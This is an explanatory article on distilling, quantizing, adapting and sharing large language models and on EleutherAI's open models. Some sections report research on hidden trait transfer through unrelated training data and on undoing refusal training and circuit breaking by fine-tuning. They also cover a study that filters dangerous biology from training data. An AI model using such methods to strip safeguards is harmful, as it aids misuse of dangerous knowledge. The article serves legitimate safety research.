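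d · (η JᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

So the step never moves the student against the teacher's change, and it moves the student along that change whenever the trait alters the numbers at all. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so its movement need not align with d. This also fits the experiments on λ, because a student built from the same model as its teacher begins very close to the teacher's final weights.

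In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), two student models were trained on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model that had been told to love cats. The student built on that Qwen model answered "cat" 57% to 80% of the time, depending on the training settings. The student built on Llama gave that answer a few percent of the time, up from none in 1,000 answers.

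In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used EleutherAI's small Pythia models to separate the things two copies of a model share. They counted the students that were more likely than any control student to name the teacher's favourite animal, and measured the size of the gain in those cases.

| Teacher and student have in common | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
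|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the text, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The teacher and student therefore don't strictly need a shared start, but the effect is weak without one. A shared start matters less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. With on-policy distillation, the preference transferred between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of the 30 a different model was a better teacher than a copy of the student's own base.

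Blank and colleagues offer a mechanism for this transfer. An instruction to love cats shifts the model's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, and fine-tuning on the numbers teaches the student nearly the same shift. A different base model represents cats with a different direction, so the numbers have little effect on it. Instructions that did not act like a single shift did not transfer. More complicated traits transfer only in part. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learned to reproduce an arbitrary mathematical function, and its predictions accounted for 92% of the variation in the function's outputs. A student with the same base model reached 38% after training on teacher output unrelated to the function.

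### A censored teacher and an uncensored student

On 29 July 2026 the San Francisco company CTGT published a test in which a much more conspicuous trait did not transfer. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that avoids or softens politically sensitive subjects. They trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on its answers to financial reasoning problems, then asked both models paired questions, such as one about the famine of China's Great Leap Forward and one about the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI judges from different American companies scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured selective avoidance as the difference in score between the Chinese question and its counterpart.

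On 76 pairs about core political topics, the teacher's gap was 45.45 points. The student's gap was −1.39, which was not significantly different, statistically, from the 0.43 of gpt-oss-120b before training. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the theory had been that the student would inherit some censorship through "a kind of subliminal learning".

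The research on subliminal learning gives little reason to expect gpt-oss-120b to inherit DeepSeek V4 Flash's avoidance of certain subjects. The two models do not share a starting model, and the student trained on the teacher's text instead of its output probabilities. The training problems were financial, so the student had few chances to see the teacher avoid a subject. It may also have learned little that was specific to the teacher, because a version of gpt-oss-120b trained on its own corrected answers improved just as much at financial reasoning. A student built on DeepSeek's base model could have turned out differently, but Yu and colleagues do not report one. CTGT also has a commercial interest in the result, since the same announcement promotes its finance models.

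Results from R1's students are consistent with this. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 refuses or answers with a stock statement, and the six students, built on Qwen and Llama, did the same on only 0.15% to 0.30% of them. Students do pick up the censorship easily when the training text contains it. Adding 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a 1,000-example reasoning set produced a student that censored its answers to 95.5% of 200 other questions on the subject.

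Training on ordinary prose can also transfer traits between model families unintentionally. According to the forum post *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, OLMo-3-32B called itself Claude in 52.8% of answers after training on responses from Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 2.8% after training on human-written ones. Responses from DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had little such effect. So CTGT's finding is limited to one trait, one pair of models and one kind of training text.

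### Which claims carry over?

A distilled model can provide evidence of what its teacher's output can teach. If it solves problems that its base model could not, training on the teacher's text was enough to produce the gain. To attribute the gain to that particular teacher, a researcher also needs to compare the model with one distilled from another teacher or one trained on its own corrected answers. Researchers can also reasonably use a distilled model to study habits that appear in nearly all of the teacher's text, such as its grammar and its pauses to reconsider.

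A distilled model does not reliably reproduce the large model's refusals and failures. Someone who studied political refusals in R1's students would wrongly conclude that R1 answers almost every question it avoids, and DistilGPT-2 fails a task that GPT-2 nearly always gets right. A trait that appears in the student may also have come from its base model. For example, OLMo-3-32B called itself GPT in 25.6% of answers before it had any instruction training. When the teacher and student have the same base model, reading the training text cannot rule out that the student inherited a trait from the teacher.

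Confirming a claim about the teacher's mechanisms requires its weights. If a student was built by copying the teacher's layers, a circuit found in it is a good guide to where to look in the teacher. A circuit in a student trained only on the teacher's text may come from the student's base model instead. When the teacher is closed, researchers can still give it and the student the same questions and report how often their answers agree, along with the agreement rate for a control student. The questions must test the behaviour under study, because a model can write fluently and still get that behaviour wrong, as DistilGPT-2 does when it gets the names backwards.

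## What other methods let people run and adapt large models on modest hardware?

Distillation replaces a large model with a different, smaller one. If the owner has published the weights, a researcher can instead keep the original model and store its weights in fewer bits or split the computation with other people. The researcher can also fine-tune the model on modest hardware by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged.

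### Storing weights in fewer bits

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small set of values. Four bits can represent 16 integers, for example −8 to 7. The software divides a group of weights by a shared number, the scale s, rounds the results and stores the integers. To use the weights, it multiplies by the scale again:

q = round(w / s)

restored weight = s × q

Suppose a group contains the weights 0.70, −0.32, 0.18 and 0.04. Dividing the largest by 7 gives a scale of 0.1.

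| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.32 | −3.2 | −3 | −0.30 | 0.02 |
| 0.18 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The rounding error is never more than half the scale, which is 0.05 here. The largest weight sets the scale, so one unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the first weight were 2.80, the scale would be 0.4, and both 0.18 and 0.04 would become zero. The software therefore works on small groups. A common 4-bit format, Q4_0, gives every block of 32 weights its own scale.

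A model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB at 16 bits per weight and 35 GB at 4 bits. Storing a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, which brings the 4-bit version to about 39 GB. The 16-bit version needs two H100 GPUs, while the 4-bit version fits on one 48 GB card with some room left for the cache.

### LLM.int8(), GPTQ and GGUF

People often list these three names as alternatives, but LLM.int8() and GPTQ are ways of rounding, and GGUF is a file format.

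LLM.int8() uses 8 bits, which halves the memory. It also does most of its arithmetic in 8 bits, so it must round the activations (the values that pass from layer to layer) as well as the weights. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found that this rounding works poorly in larger models. From about 6.7 billion parameters, a few positions in the activation vectors hold values up to 20 times larger than the others, and they ruin the scale just as the 2.80 did in the example. The model depends heavily on these positions. Setting them to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while removing the same number of random positions raised it by about 0.1%. LLM.int8() therefore handles these positions at 16 bits and everything else at 8. On a model with 13 billion parameters, simple 8-bit rounding raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, while LLM.int8() kept it at 12.45. The method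 needs no sample data, so the software can apply it while loading a model.

GPTQ goes down to 3 or 4 bits by using sample text. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, run 128 passages of web text through the model, record the activations X that reach each layer, and look for rounded weights Ŵ that minimise

‖WX − ŴX‖²

GPTQ measures the error in a layer's output, so errors in individual weights matter only if they change that output. It rounds one weight at a time and adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate. Suppose two weights are both 0.34, each must be rounded to the nearest 0.1, and their inputs are always equal, so only their sum, 0.68, matters. Plain rounding gives 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.3, adds the missing 0.04 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.38 to 0.4. The sum is then 0.7, which reduces the error from 0.08 to 0.02.

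GPTQ took about four hours on one GPU to compress OPT-175B, an open-weight Meta model the size of GPT-3. The model's perplexity (lower is better) was 8.34 at 16 bits. At 4 bits it was 8.37 with GPTQ and 10.54 with plain rounding. At 3 bits it was 8.68 with GPTQ and about 7,300 with plain rounding, which made the model unusable. The 3-bit GPTQ model took 63 GB and ran on a single 80 GB GPU instead of five.

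GGUF is the file format used by llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs models on ordinary processors as well as GPUs. The llama.cpp project introduced the format in August 2023, according to the UK National Archives' catalogue entry *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*. One GGUF file contains the weights, the tokeniser data and the settings for loading the model. The weights can be stored in any of a dozen or more rounding schemes, including Q4_0. A newer family of schemes, the K-quants, groups weights into blocks of 256 and also rounds the scaling factors. If the file is larger than the computer's memory, llama.cpp can read the rest from disk, but Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, warns that this is slower.

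### How much quality does rounding cost?

The developers of llama.cpp worked out these schemes in online discussions, and for years users chose between them based mostly on anecdotes. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) compared 13 of them on one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The average below covers five tests of school maths, common sense, following instructions, general knowledge and truthfulness. The speed is for generating text on a server without a GPU.

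| Format | File size | Average score | School maths (GSM8K) | Perplexity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 16.1 GB | 69.5 | 77.6 | 7.32 | 2.8 |
| Q8_0, 8 bits | 8.5 GB | 69.4 | 77.5 | 7.33 | 5.0 |
| Q5_0, 5 bits | 5.6 GB | 69.9 | 79.1 | 7.43 | 6.7 |
| Q4_K_S, 4 bits | 4.7 GB | 69.2 | 77.3 | 7.62 | 4.7 |
| Q3_K_S, 3 bits | 3.7 GB | 65.5 | 68.3 | 8.96 | 9.9 |

Scores barely change down to 4 bits. Kurt attributes the 5-bit model's small lead over the original to noise in the tests. The drop at 3 bits is too large to be noise, especially in maths, where a single mistake makes the answer wrong. The quantization scheme matters as much as the number of bits, since another 3-bit format, only 0.7 GB larger, scored 74.1 on maths. Smaller weights also speed up generation, because the processor has to read the weights from memory for every token and smaller ones take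 less time to read.

Perplexity rises from 7.32 for the original model to 7.62 for the 4-bit version, which means the 4-bit model gives the actual next token about 4% less probability on average. Its predictions therefore differ from the original's, even though it answers about as many questions correctly. Kurt did not measure how often the two models give the same answer, which someone using the 4-bit copy to study the original would want to know. The tests also cover only one model and mostly short answers, and Kurt cites earlier work that found very low bit widths especially risky for long chains of reasoning.

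### Fine-tuning with a small add-on

Quantization helps with running a model, but fine-tuning all the weights of a large one takes several times as much memory as storing them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, avoid most of that cost by freezing the original weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds a trainable product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix:

new W = W + BA

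If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number that the user picks. In GPT-3, the matrices that LoRA adapts have 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns. With r = 4, the counts are:

- W: 12,288 × 12,288 ≈ 151 million parameters
- B and A together: 2 × 12,288 × 4 = 98,304 parameters

Fine-tuning thus changes about 1,500 times fewer numbers per matrix. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. After training, the user can add BA to W, which makes the adapted model as fast as the original, and can later subtract BA to get the original back.

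Training software only needs to keep gradients and running averages for the parameters it changes, so changing only a small share of them saves memory. For GPT-3, this cut training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB and the file stored for each adapted version from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred adapted versions would take 354 GB in total, including the one copy of the original model they share, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies.

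LoRA appears to lose little performance compared with full fine-tuning. When Hu and colleagues trained 0.3 million parameters on RoBERTa, the model averaged 87.2 on a set of English tests, compared with 86.4 when all 125 million were fine-tuned. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* reports a 2025 finding from the company Thinking Machines that LoRA, if configured correctly, can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation.

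LoRA still has to load the frozen weights, and 350 GB is out of reach for most groups. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, store them at 4 bits. During training the software restores each layer to 16 bits just before using it and updates only the adapters, which stay at 16 bits. Three refinements make this work:

- The 16 permitted values sit closer together near zero, where most weights lie, so that each value gets used about equally often.
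- The software rounds the scales as well, which saves about 3 GB on a 65-billion-parameter model.
- When GPU memory briefly overflows, the running averages that training keeps for the adapters move to the computer's main memory.

With 4-bit weights and small trainable adapters, a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA can be fine-tuned in 48 GB of memory, compared with more than 780 GB for the ordinary method. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the 4-bit weights take about 5,000 MB and the adapters only 26 MB, so users can put adapters on every layer. This proved necessary to match full fine-tuning.

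Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model in 24 hours on one GPU, and its answers reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on one chatbot test. That score is weak evidence, because another model, GPT-4, judged the answers, and Dettmers and colleagues themselves call such chatbot benchmarks untrustworthy. Their comparison with full fine-tuning is better evidence, but the main comparison used models with at most 3 billion parameters.

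Larger models now fit on one GPU. Fixstars, a software company, fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a single Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB of memory. According to Unsloth's documentation, 65 GB is enough for that model and 14 GB for gpt-oss-20b. The 65 GB figure is plausible, since 120 billion weights take about 60 GB at 4 bits each, but it leaves little memory for long texts. Software can also cause problems. The person who quotes these figures in *Unsloth gpt-oss-120b finetune on DGX Spark*, a thread on Nvidia's forum, got an error when loading the model. Without 4-bit storage, the memory requirement is much higher. LLaMA-Factory's *GPT-OSS* lists more than 44 GB for training adapters for gpt-oss-20b.

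### Sharing one copy of a very large model

None of these methods puts the largest models within reach of a single laboratory. Kimi K3's 2.78 trillion parameters need about 1.4 TB of memory at 4 bits each, the capacity of 18 H100s. Further quantization offers no easy saving, because Moonshot already publishes the weights at about 4 bits. The remaining option is for many people to share one running copy.

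Petals spreads the copy over volunteers' computers. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022), in *Petals*, tested it on BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters and takes 352 GB at 16 bits. Generating a token goes like this:

1. The user's computer turns the text so far into vectors.
2. It finds a chain of volunteer machines that between them hold all of BLOOM's layers.
3. Each machine runs the vectors through its own layers.
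4. The user's computer converts the final vectors into probabilities and picks the next token.

Volunteers can run BLOOM together by linking their machines in a chain, with each machine holding some of the model's layers. If every volunteer offered 8 GB of GPU memory, the chain would need 44 machines, or 22 with 8-bit weights. When a machine drops out, another that holds the same layers takes over. Users can also fine-tune through the chain. The volunteers' machines calculate gradients but never change BLOOM's weights, and the trained adapters stay with the user, so several people can train different adapters at once.

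Petals runs a large model across volunteers' machines. With 14 machines in Europe and North America, it produced 0.83 tokens per second, compared with at most 0.18 for a single GPU that loads each layer from main memory as needed. For large batches of text, the speeds were almost the same (179 tokens per second for Petals and 170 for the single GPU), so Petals mainly helps people who want to interact with the model. It also depends on volunteers staying connected, and it is a poor choice for confidential data, which passes through strangers' machines.

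The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) hosts the shared copy of a model on a single supercomputing cluster in Illinois. Northeastern University runs NDIF with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Unlike commercial APIs, which return only a model's output, NDIF lets researchers read and change the model's internal computations. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the software. A researcher writes an experiment in Python with the NNsight library, which converts it into a list of operations and sends them to the cluster. The cluster runs the model, carries out the operations at the right layers, and returns only the values the researcher asked to keep.

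In one example, three lines of code set three neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to a high value while the model continues the text "The truth is the", which makes it produce "lie" instead of its usual "truth". The same code runs on a small model on the researcher's own computer and on a large one at NDIF. Many people can use one copy of a model at the same time because no experiment changes the stored weights. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran NDIF and Petals on the same hardware, the two were about equally fast at ordinary text processing. NDIF was much faster at altering internals because Petals has to send the internal vectors to the user's computer and back.

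NDIF's service is free but limited to researchers with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. People elsewhere can use NNsight on their own machines. NDIF hosts models including Llama 3.1 405B and gpt-oss-20b, according to its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. It doesn't offer closed models, although Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that their owners could provide the same kind of access without giving up the weights. Other hosts are appearing, including Argonne National Laboratory, which now gives US Department of Energy researchers remote access to a range of models, according to Nextgov's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026).

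Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also measured the gap that NDIF is meant to close. They recorded the MMLU score of the largest open-weight model studied in each of 184 papers on the internal workings of models. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used small models that scored below 40%, where random guessing scores 25%. More capable open-weight models existed by then, so the researchers suggest that engineering and hardware were part of the obstacle.

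Hardware limits don't fully explain why researchers use small models. Researchers also choose them because they are easier to analyze and because earlier papers used them. Hardware explains even less today. In Kurt's tests, a 4.7 GB version of Llama 3.1 8B, which fits on an ordinary laptop, scored 62% on MMLU.

### How these methods compare with distillation

| Method | What the owner must release | What the user loses | Cost | Is it still the same model? |
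|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Distillation** | Text answers at least; weights for some versions | Much of the teacher's own behaviour, and many skills outside the training data | Running the teacher and training the student; under $600 for Alpaca | No |
| **Quantization** | Weights | 0.3 to 1.5 points on average at 4 bits and up to 4 points at 3 bits, in Kurt's tests | About four GPU-hours for 175 billion parameters with GPTQ | Nearly: the same design with rounded weights |
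| **LoRA and QLoRA** | Weights | Little, compared with full fine-tuning | One GPU for a day at 65 billion parameters | The original plus a removable add-on |
| **Petals** | Weights | Speed and privacy | Volunteers' GPUs | Yes, with 8-bit weights |
| **NDIF** | Weights | Free choice of model | Free to eligible researchers; public money pays | Yes |

Developers often combine these methods. Nomic's GPT4All, for example, is a distilled model with a small trained add-on, published with its weights rounded to 4 bits. An odd answer from such a model could come from the teacher, the base model, the add-on or the rounding. Running the same prompt on the 16-bit version is an easy way to check whether rounding is the cause, but separating the other three takes more work.

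## What did EleutherAI add by training and releasing its own models?

Quantization, LoRA and shared hosting all start from published weights. OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-3 when it introduced the model in 2020, and EleutherAI began as an attempt to make a substitute. In July 2020, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened a Discord server for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 in public. According to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), few of the early members came from academic machine learning, and most were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers in other fields.

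### Borrowed computers

As an undergraduate in Germany in 2019, Leahy had already used about $43,000 worth of Google's computing to copy GPT-2, but the copy was much weaker than the original, according to *Open-source Language Models* (Huang, 2023). He still had access to TPUs, Google's AI chips, through a Google programme for researchers, and EleutherAI trained its first models on them.

In January 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave promised EleutherAI free use of enough GPUs to train a model of GPT-3's size. EleutherAI (2021) recalled in a history of its first year that it agreed in return to thank CoreWeave loudly, publish the weights, and distil the model to make it cheaper to run. By mid-2021 EleutherAI's code could handle 175 billion parameters, but a global GPU shortage delayed the hardware. The largest model it later trained has 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3.

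Volunteers' time was also limited. When EleutherAI became a non-profit institute in early 2023, it explained that few people could keep up research on top of a forty-hour job. Donations and grants then let more than twenty contributors work full-time. Leahy and Black had left to found Conjecture, which works on AI safety, and Stella Biderman became one of three people running the institute. The institute has since shrunk, and now lists 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers.

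### From the Pile to GPT-NeoX-20B

OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so EleutherAI assembled its own. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes 825 GiB of mostly English text from 22 sources. Gao and colleagues repeated the sources they thought best, so one pass through the Pile includes Wikipedia three times. Counting these repeats, filtered web pages make up 18% of the text, biomedical papers 14% and books 12%. The rest includes computer code, court opinions, patents and film subtitles. They also trained models of GPT-2's size on the Pile and on ordinary web text. The models trained on the Pile predicted every part of it better, and also did better on outside tests.

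Most of the books in the Pile came from a collection named Books3. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) traces Books3 to a copy of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. Anyone can look this up because EleutherAI documented its sources.

EleutherAI trained four sets of models on the Pile:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Donor of the computing | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
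| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | Google | MIT |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | Google | Apache 2.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | CoreWeave | Apache 2.0 |
| Pythia | April 2023 | 16 models, 70 million to 12 billion | Stability AI | Apache 2.0 |

Both licences let anyone use, change and redistribute the weights, including in commercial products. EleutherAI had regarded GPT-Neo as a practice run and left the finished weights on its hard drives for months before releasing them, and it was surprised when people downloaded them more than 100,000 times. GPT-NeoX-20B took 96 GPUs about 76 days to train, but anyone with a 48 GB workstation card could run it.

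*GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) compares EleutherAI's models with OpenAI's paid GPT-3 models on the same tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contained no worked examples. The sizes of OpenAI's models are estimates because OpenAI had not confirmed them.

| Test | GPT-J, 6 billion | GPT-3 "Curie", about 6.7 billion | GPT-NeoX-20B | GPT-3 "Davinci", 175 billion |
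|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 68.3 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 51.8 | 50.5 | 53.5 | 59.2 |
| School science (ARC Challenge) | 34.0 | 33.4 | 38.0 | 43.5 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 17.0 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 23.8 | 2.5 | 57.0 | 76.9 |

GPT-J roughly matched the GPT-3 model of its own size but was much better at arithmetic. Black and colleagues suspect this is because the Pile contains a lot of mathematics. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 3 points below the full GPT-3 on LAMBADA, 15 below on trivia and 20 below on addition. With five worked examples in the prompt, it got 99.2% of the additions right. Black and colleagues could not afford to run GPT-3 with examples, so there is no matching figure.

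They ran these tests with EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, which gives every model the same prompts and scores the answers in the same way. Published scores often differ for reasons unrelated to the model, as when Guha and colleagues and DeepSeek got very different results for the same student. *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, Biderman's statement to a US Senate forum, described this as a general problem that only public test code and data can fix. Each test has a version number, so researchers can repeat an old measurement exactly even if the test has since changed.

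### Pythia: the same training, sixteen times

GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B are hard to compare because EleutherAI trained them with different code, different tokenisers and different amounts of text. Size is therefore only one possible reason for any difference in their abilities. EleutherAI designed Pythia (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) to remove the other differences. Pythia has eight sizes of model, and EleutherAI trained each one twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicate documents.

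Each training step used 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, and training lasted 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. Within each set of eight, every model was trained on the same passages in the same order. The team saved a checkpoint before training began, at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps, for a total of 154 per model. The most similar suites had far fewer: 30 for GPT-Neo, 8 for BLOOM and 2 for Meta's OPT. EleutherAI also published a tool that rebuilds the exact batch of text used at any training step.

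Suppose the 1.4-billion-parameter model can answer a question at step 60,000 and the 410-million-parameter model cannot. Both have been trained on the same 126 billion tokens, so the difference comes from model size or from settings that vary with it. If the larger model could not answer the question at step 59,000, a researcher can list all the text it was trained on between those steps.

A researcher can also rerun the end of training with something changed. Biderman and colleagues took models of four sizes back to the checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and resumed training. On WinoBias, which tests whether a model matches pronouns to stereotyped occupations, all four chose the stereotype less often, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring pronouns that went against them.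 Since everything else stayed the same, the pronouns must have caused the change. To keep training consistent, EleutherAI did not tune each model for its best performance, but the suite still scored about as well as OPT models of equal size.

### What does a model memorise?

Language models sometimes repeat parts of their training text word for word, which is a serious problem if the text contains someone's address. The Pythia team counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. Memorised passages were spread almost evenly through the training order, although the team had expected more near the end, because the model has had less time to blend recent text into what it already knows. Their counts closely followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that random events produce when they happen at a constant average rate. A developer therefore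 can't protect sensitive text by placing it at the beginning or end of training.

In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested whether a cheaper training run could predict what a full model will memorise. They used smaller Pythia models and early checkpoints to predict which passages the finished 12-billion-parameter model had memorised. Precision is the share of predicted passages that the model had memorised, and recall is the share of memorised passages that were predicted. The cost column assumes, as they did, that cost is proportional to parameters times tokens.

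| Predictor | Share of the full training cost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70-million model, fully trained | 0.6% | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 1.4-billion model, fully trained | 12% | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 6.9-billion model, fully trained | 58% | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| 12-billion model, early checkpoint | 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| 12-billion model, late checkpoint | 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% |

A passage that a small model has memorised will almost certainly be memorised by the large one too. But a developer worried about memorisation needs to find all the passages the large model will memorise, and the smallest model misses four out of five of them. Catching most of these passages required spending most of the money that testing a small model first was supposed to save. This also limits what researchers can learn about a large model's privacy risks by studying a small one, even when both have had identical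 training.

### When does an ability appear?

Earlier work on GPT-J had shown that it was better at arithmetic involving numbers that appear often in the Pile. Pythia let researchers see when in training this starts. The team asked questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" at many checkpoints and counted how often the first number had appeared in the text each checkpoint had seen. They did the same with trivia questions, counting how often the names in them had appeared.

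For roughly the first 65,000 steps, or 45% of training, there was no link between frequency and accuracy at any model size. A link then appeared in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, but stayed largely absent in smaller ones. On multiplication, the gap between the most common and the rarest tenth of the numbers kept widening until the end of training. Models with fewer than a billion parameters hardly learned the arithmetic at all, even with 16 worked examples in the prompt. A study of only small models would have found that frequency doesn't matter. The experiment shows only a correlation, and common numbers may be easier for other reasons too.

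Other researchers have traced abilities through the same checkpoints. They often test whether a model can name the recipient of a gift, a task on which DistilGPT-2 scored below chance. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found a similar dip in Pythia. Early in training the models prefer the wrong name, most strongly at some point in the first 3,000 steps, and then they recover. In GPT-2, some attention heads copy names and others suppress the repeated one. The paper's title suggests that the dip occurs because copying develops first.

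*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) looked for the components responsible for particular abilities at all 154 checkpoints and found that models of different sizes tend to gain an ability after training on about the same number of tokens. These results might be peculiar to one training run, but there are now nine more runs of the 160-million-parameter model with different random starting weights and data order, and *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) used all ten. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) checks the timing of one such ability against Ai2's OLMo models, which have a different design and different training text.

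### The argument over releasing weights

Huang's account suggests that OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, meant to guard against misuse, was not very effective. In August 2019, three months before OpenAI published the full model, two Brown University master's students with no language modelling experience released a close copy, which they had trained using about $50,000 worth of Google's computing.

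When Black and colleagues released GPT-NeoX-20B, they also published EleutherAI's case for releasing it. They argued that safety researchers outside a few companies need large models because some abilities don't appear in small ones, and they listed papers on privacy and bias that earlier open releases had made possible. They also thought that governments and companies rich enough to train such models were far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm with them. In response to the concern that release would speed up AI development, they argued that the most aggressive laboratories already had better models, and that the most valuable secret, that making models bigger works, was already public.

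The first argument has held up well, as the work on Pythia shows. The second is weaker because it compares one individual with one company. A downloadable model reaches many individuals, and the harm a company might do does not cancel the harm those individuals might do. The third depends on the model being less capable than the leading ones. Black and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that their argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release". GPT-NeoX-20B was weaker than a model that OpenAI was already selling access to, so publishing it gave spammers little new capability. This isn't necessarily true of every later model.

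Closed models have their own dangers, and Biderman argued in a statement to the Senate forum that companies merely hide these dangers. People easily get around the safety filters on commercial models, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data. The criticism of filters is fair, but the owner of a closed model can still monitor its use, fix faults and cut off abusers, which OpenAI gave as a reason for keeping GPT-3 behind an API.

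The stakes have also risen as models have become more capable. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make biological, chemical or similar weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to twelve months, which would put them level with Claude Opus 4's general abilities by about mid-2026. The added risk of a release is the harm people could do with the weights but not with a search engine or a closed model. Neither Black and colleagues nor Huang measured it.

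### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers usually make a model safer after training it, by teaching it to refuse. The knowledge stays in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can typically bring it back with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried to keep the model from learning the material in the first place. Their filter works in two stages:

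1. A program searches every training document for terms from a list, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on risky areas of biology. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of the terms and go straight into the training set.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it judges to be about the dangerous subject.

The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. In the stricter version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed everything the list had flagged, 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and the same design as Pythia on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text.

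O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions. The questions are harmless, but being able to answer them correlates with having dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version that did not show the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on general knowledge and common sense.

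The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology for up to 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous biology.

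Filtered models can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and they answered well when given the abstract of the relevant paper. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text at once. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can look up the text can also read it without a model, so the model may add little. They also tried training on deliberately false biology, which didn't help and often raised the filtered models' scores.

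These are good results for a method that takes little compute. But the questions measure factual recall, which is only part of what making a weapon would take, and the models are small and well below the best of their size. A determined attacker could also use far more compute than 17 hours on two GPUs. Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't repair models that are already public. For subjects that a developer can define in advance, however, it weakens the argument that publishing weights means publishing every ability that a few hours of fine-tuning can restore.

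### Working in public with little money

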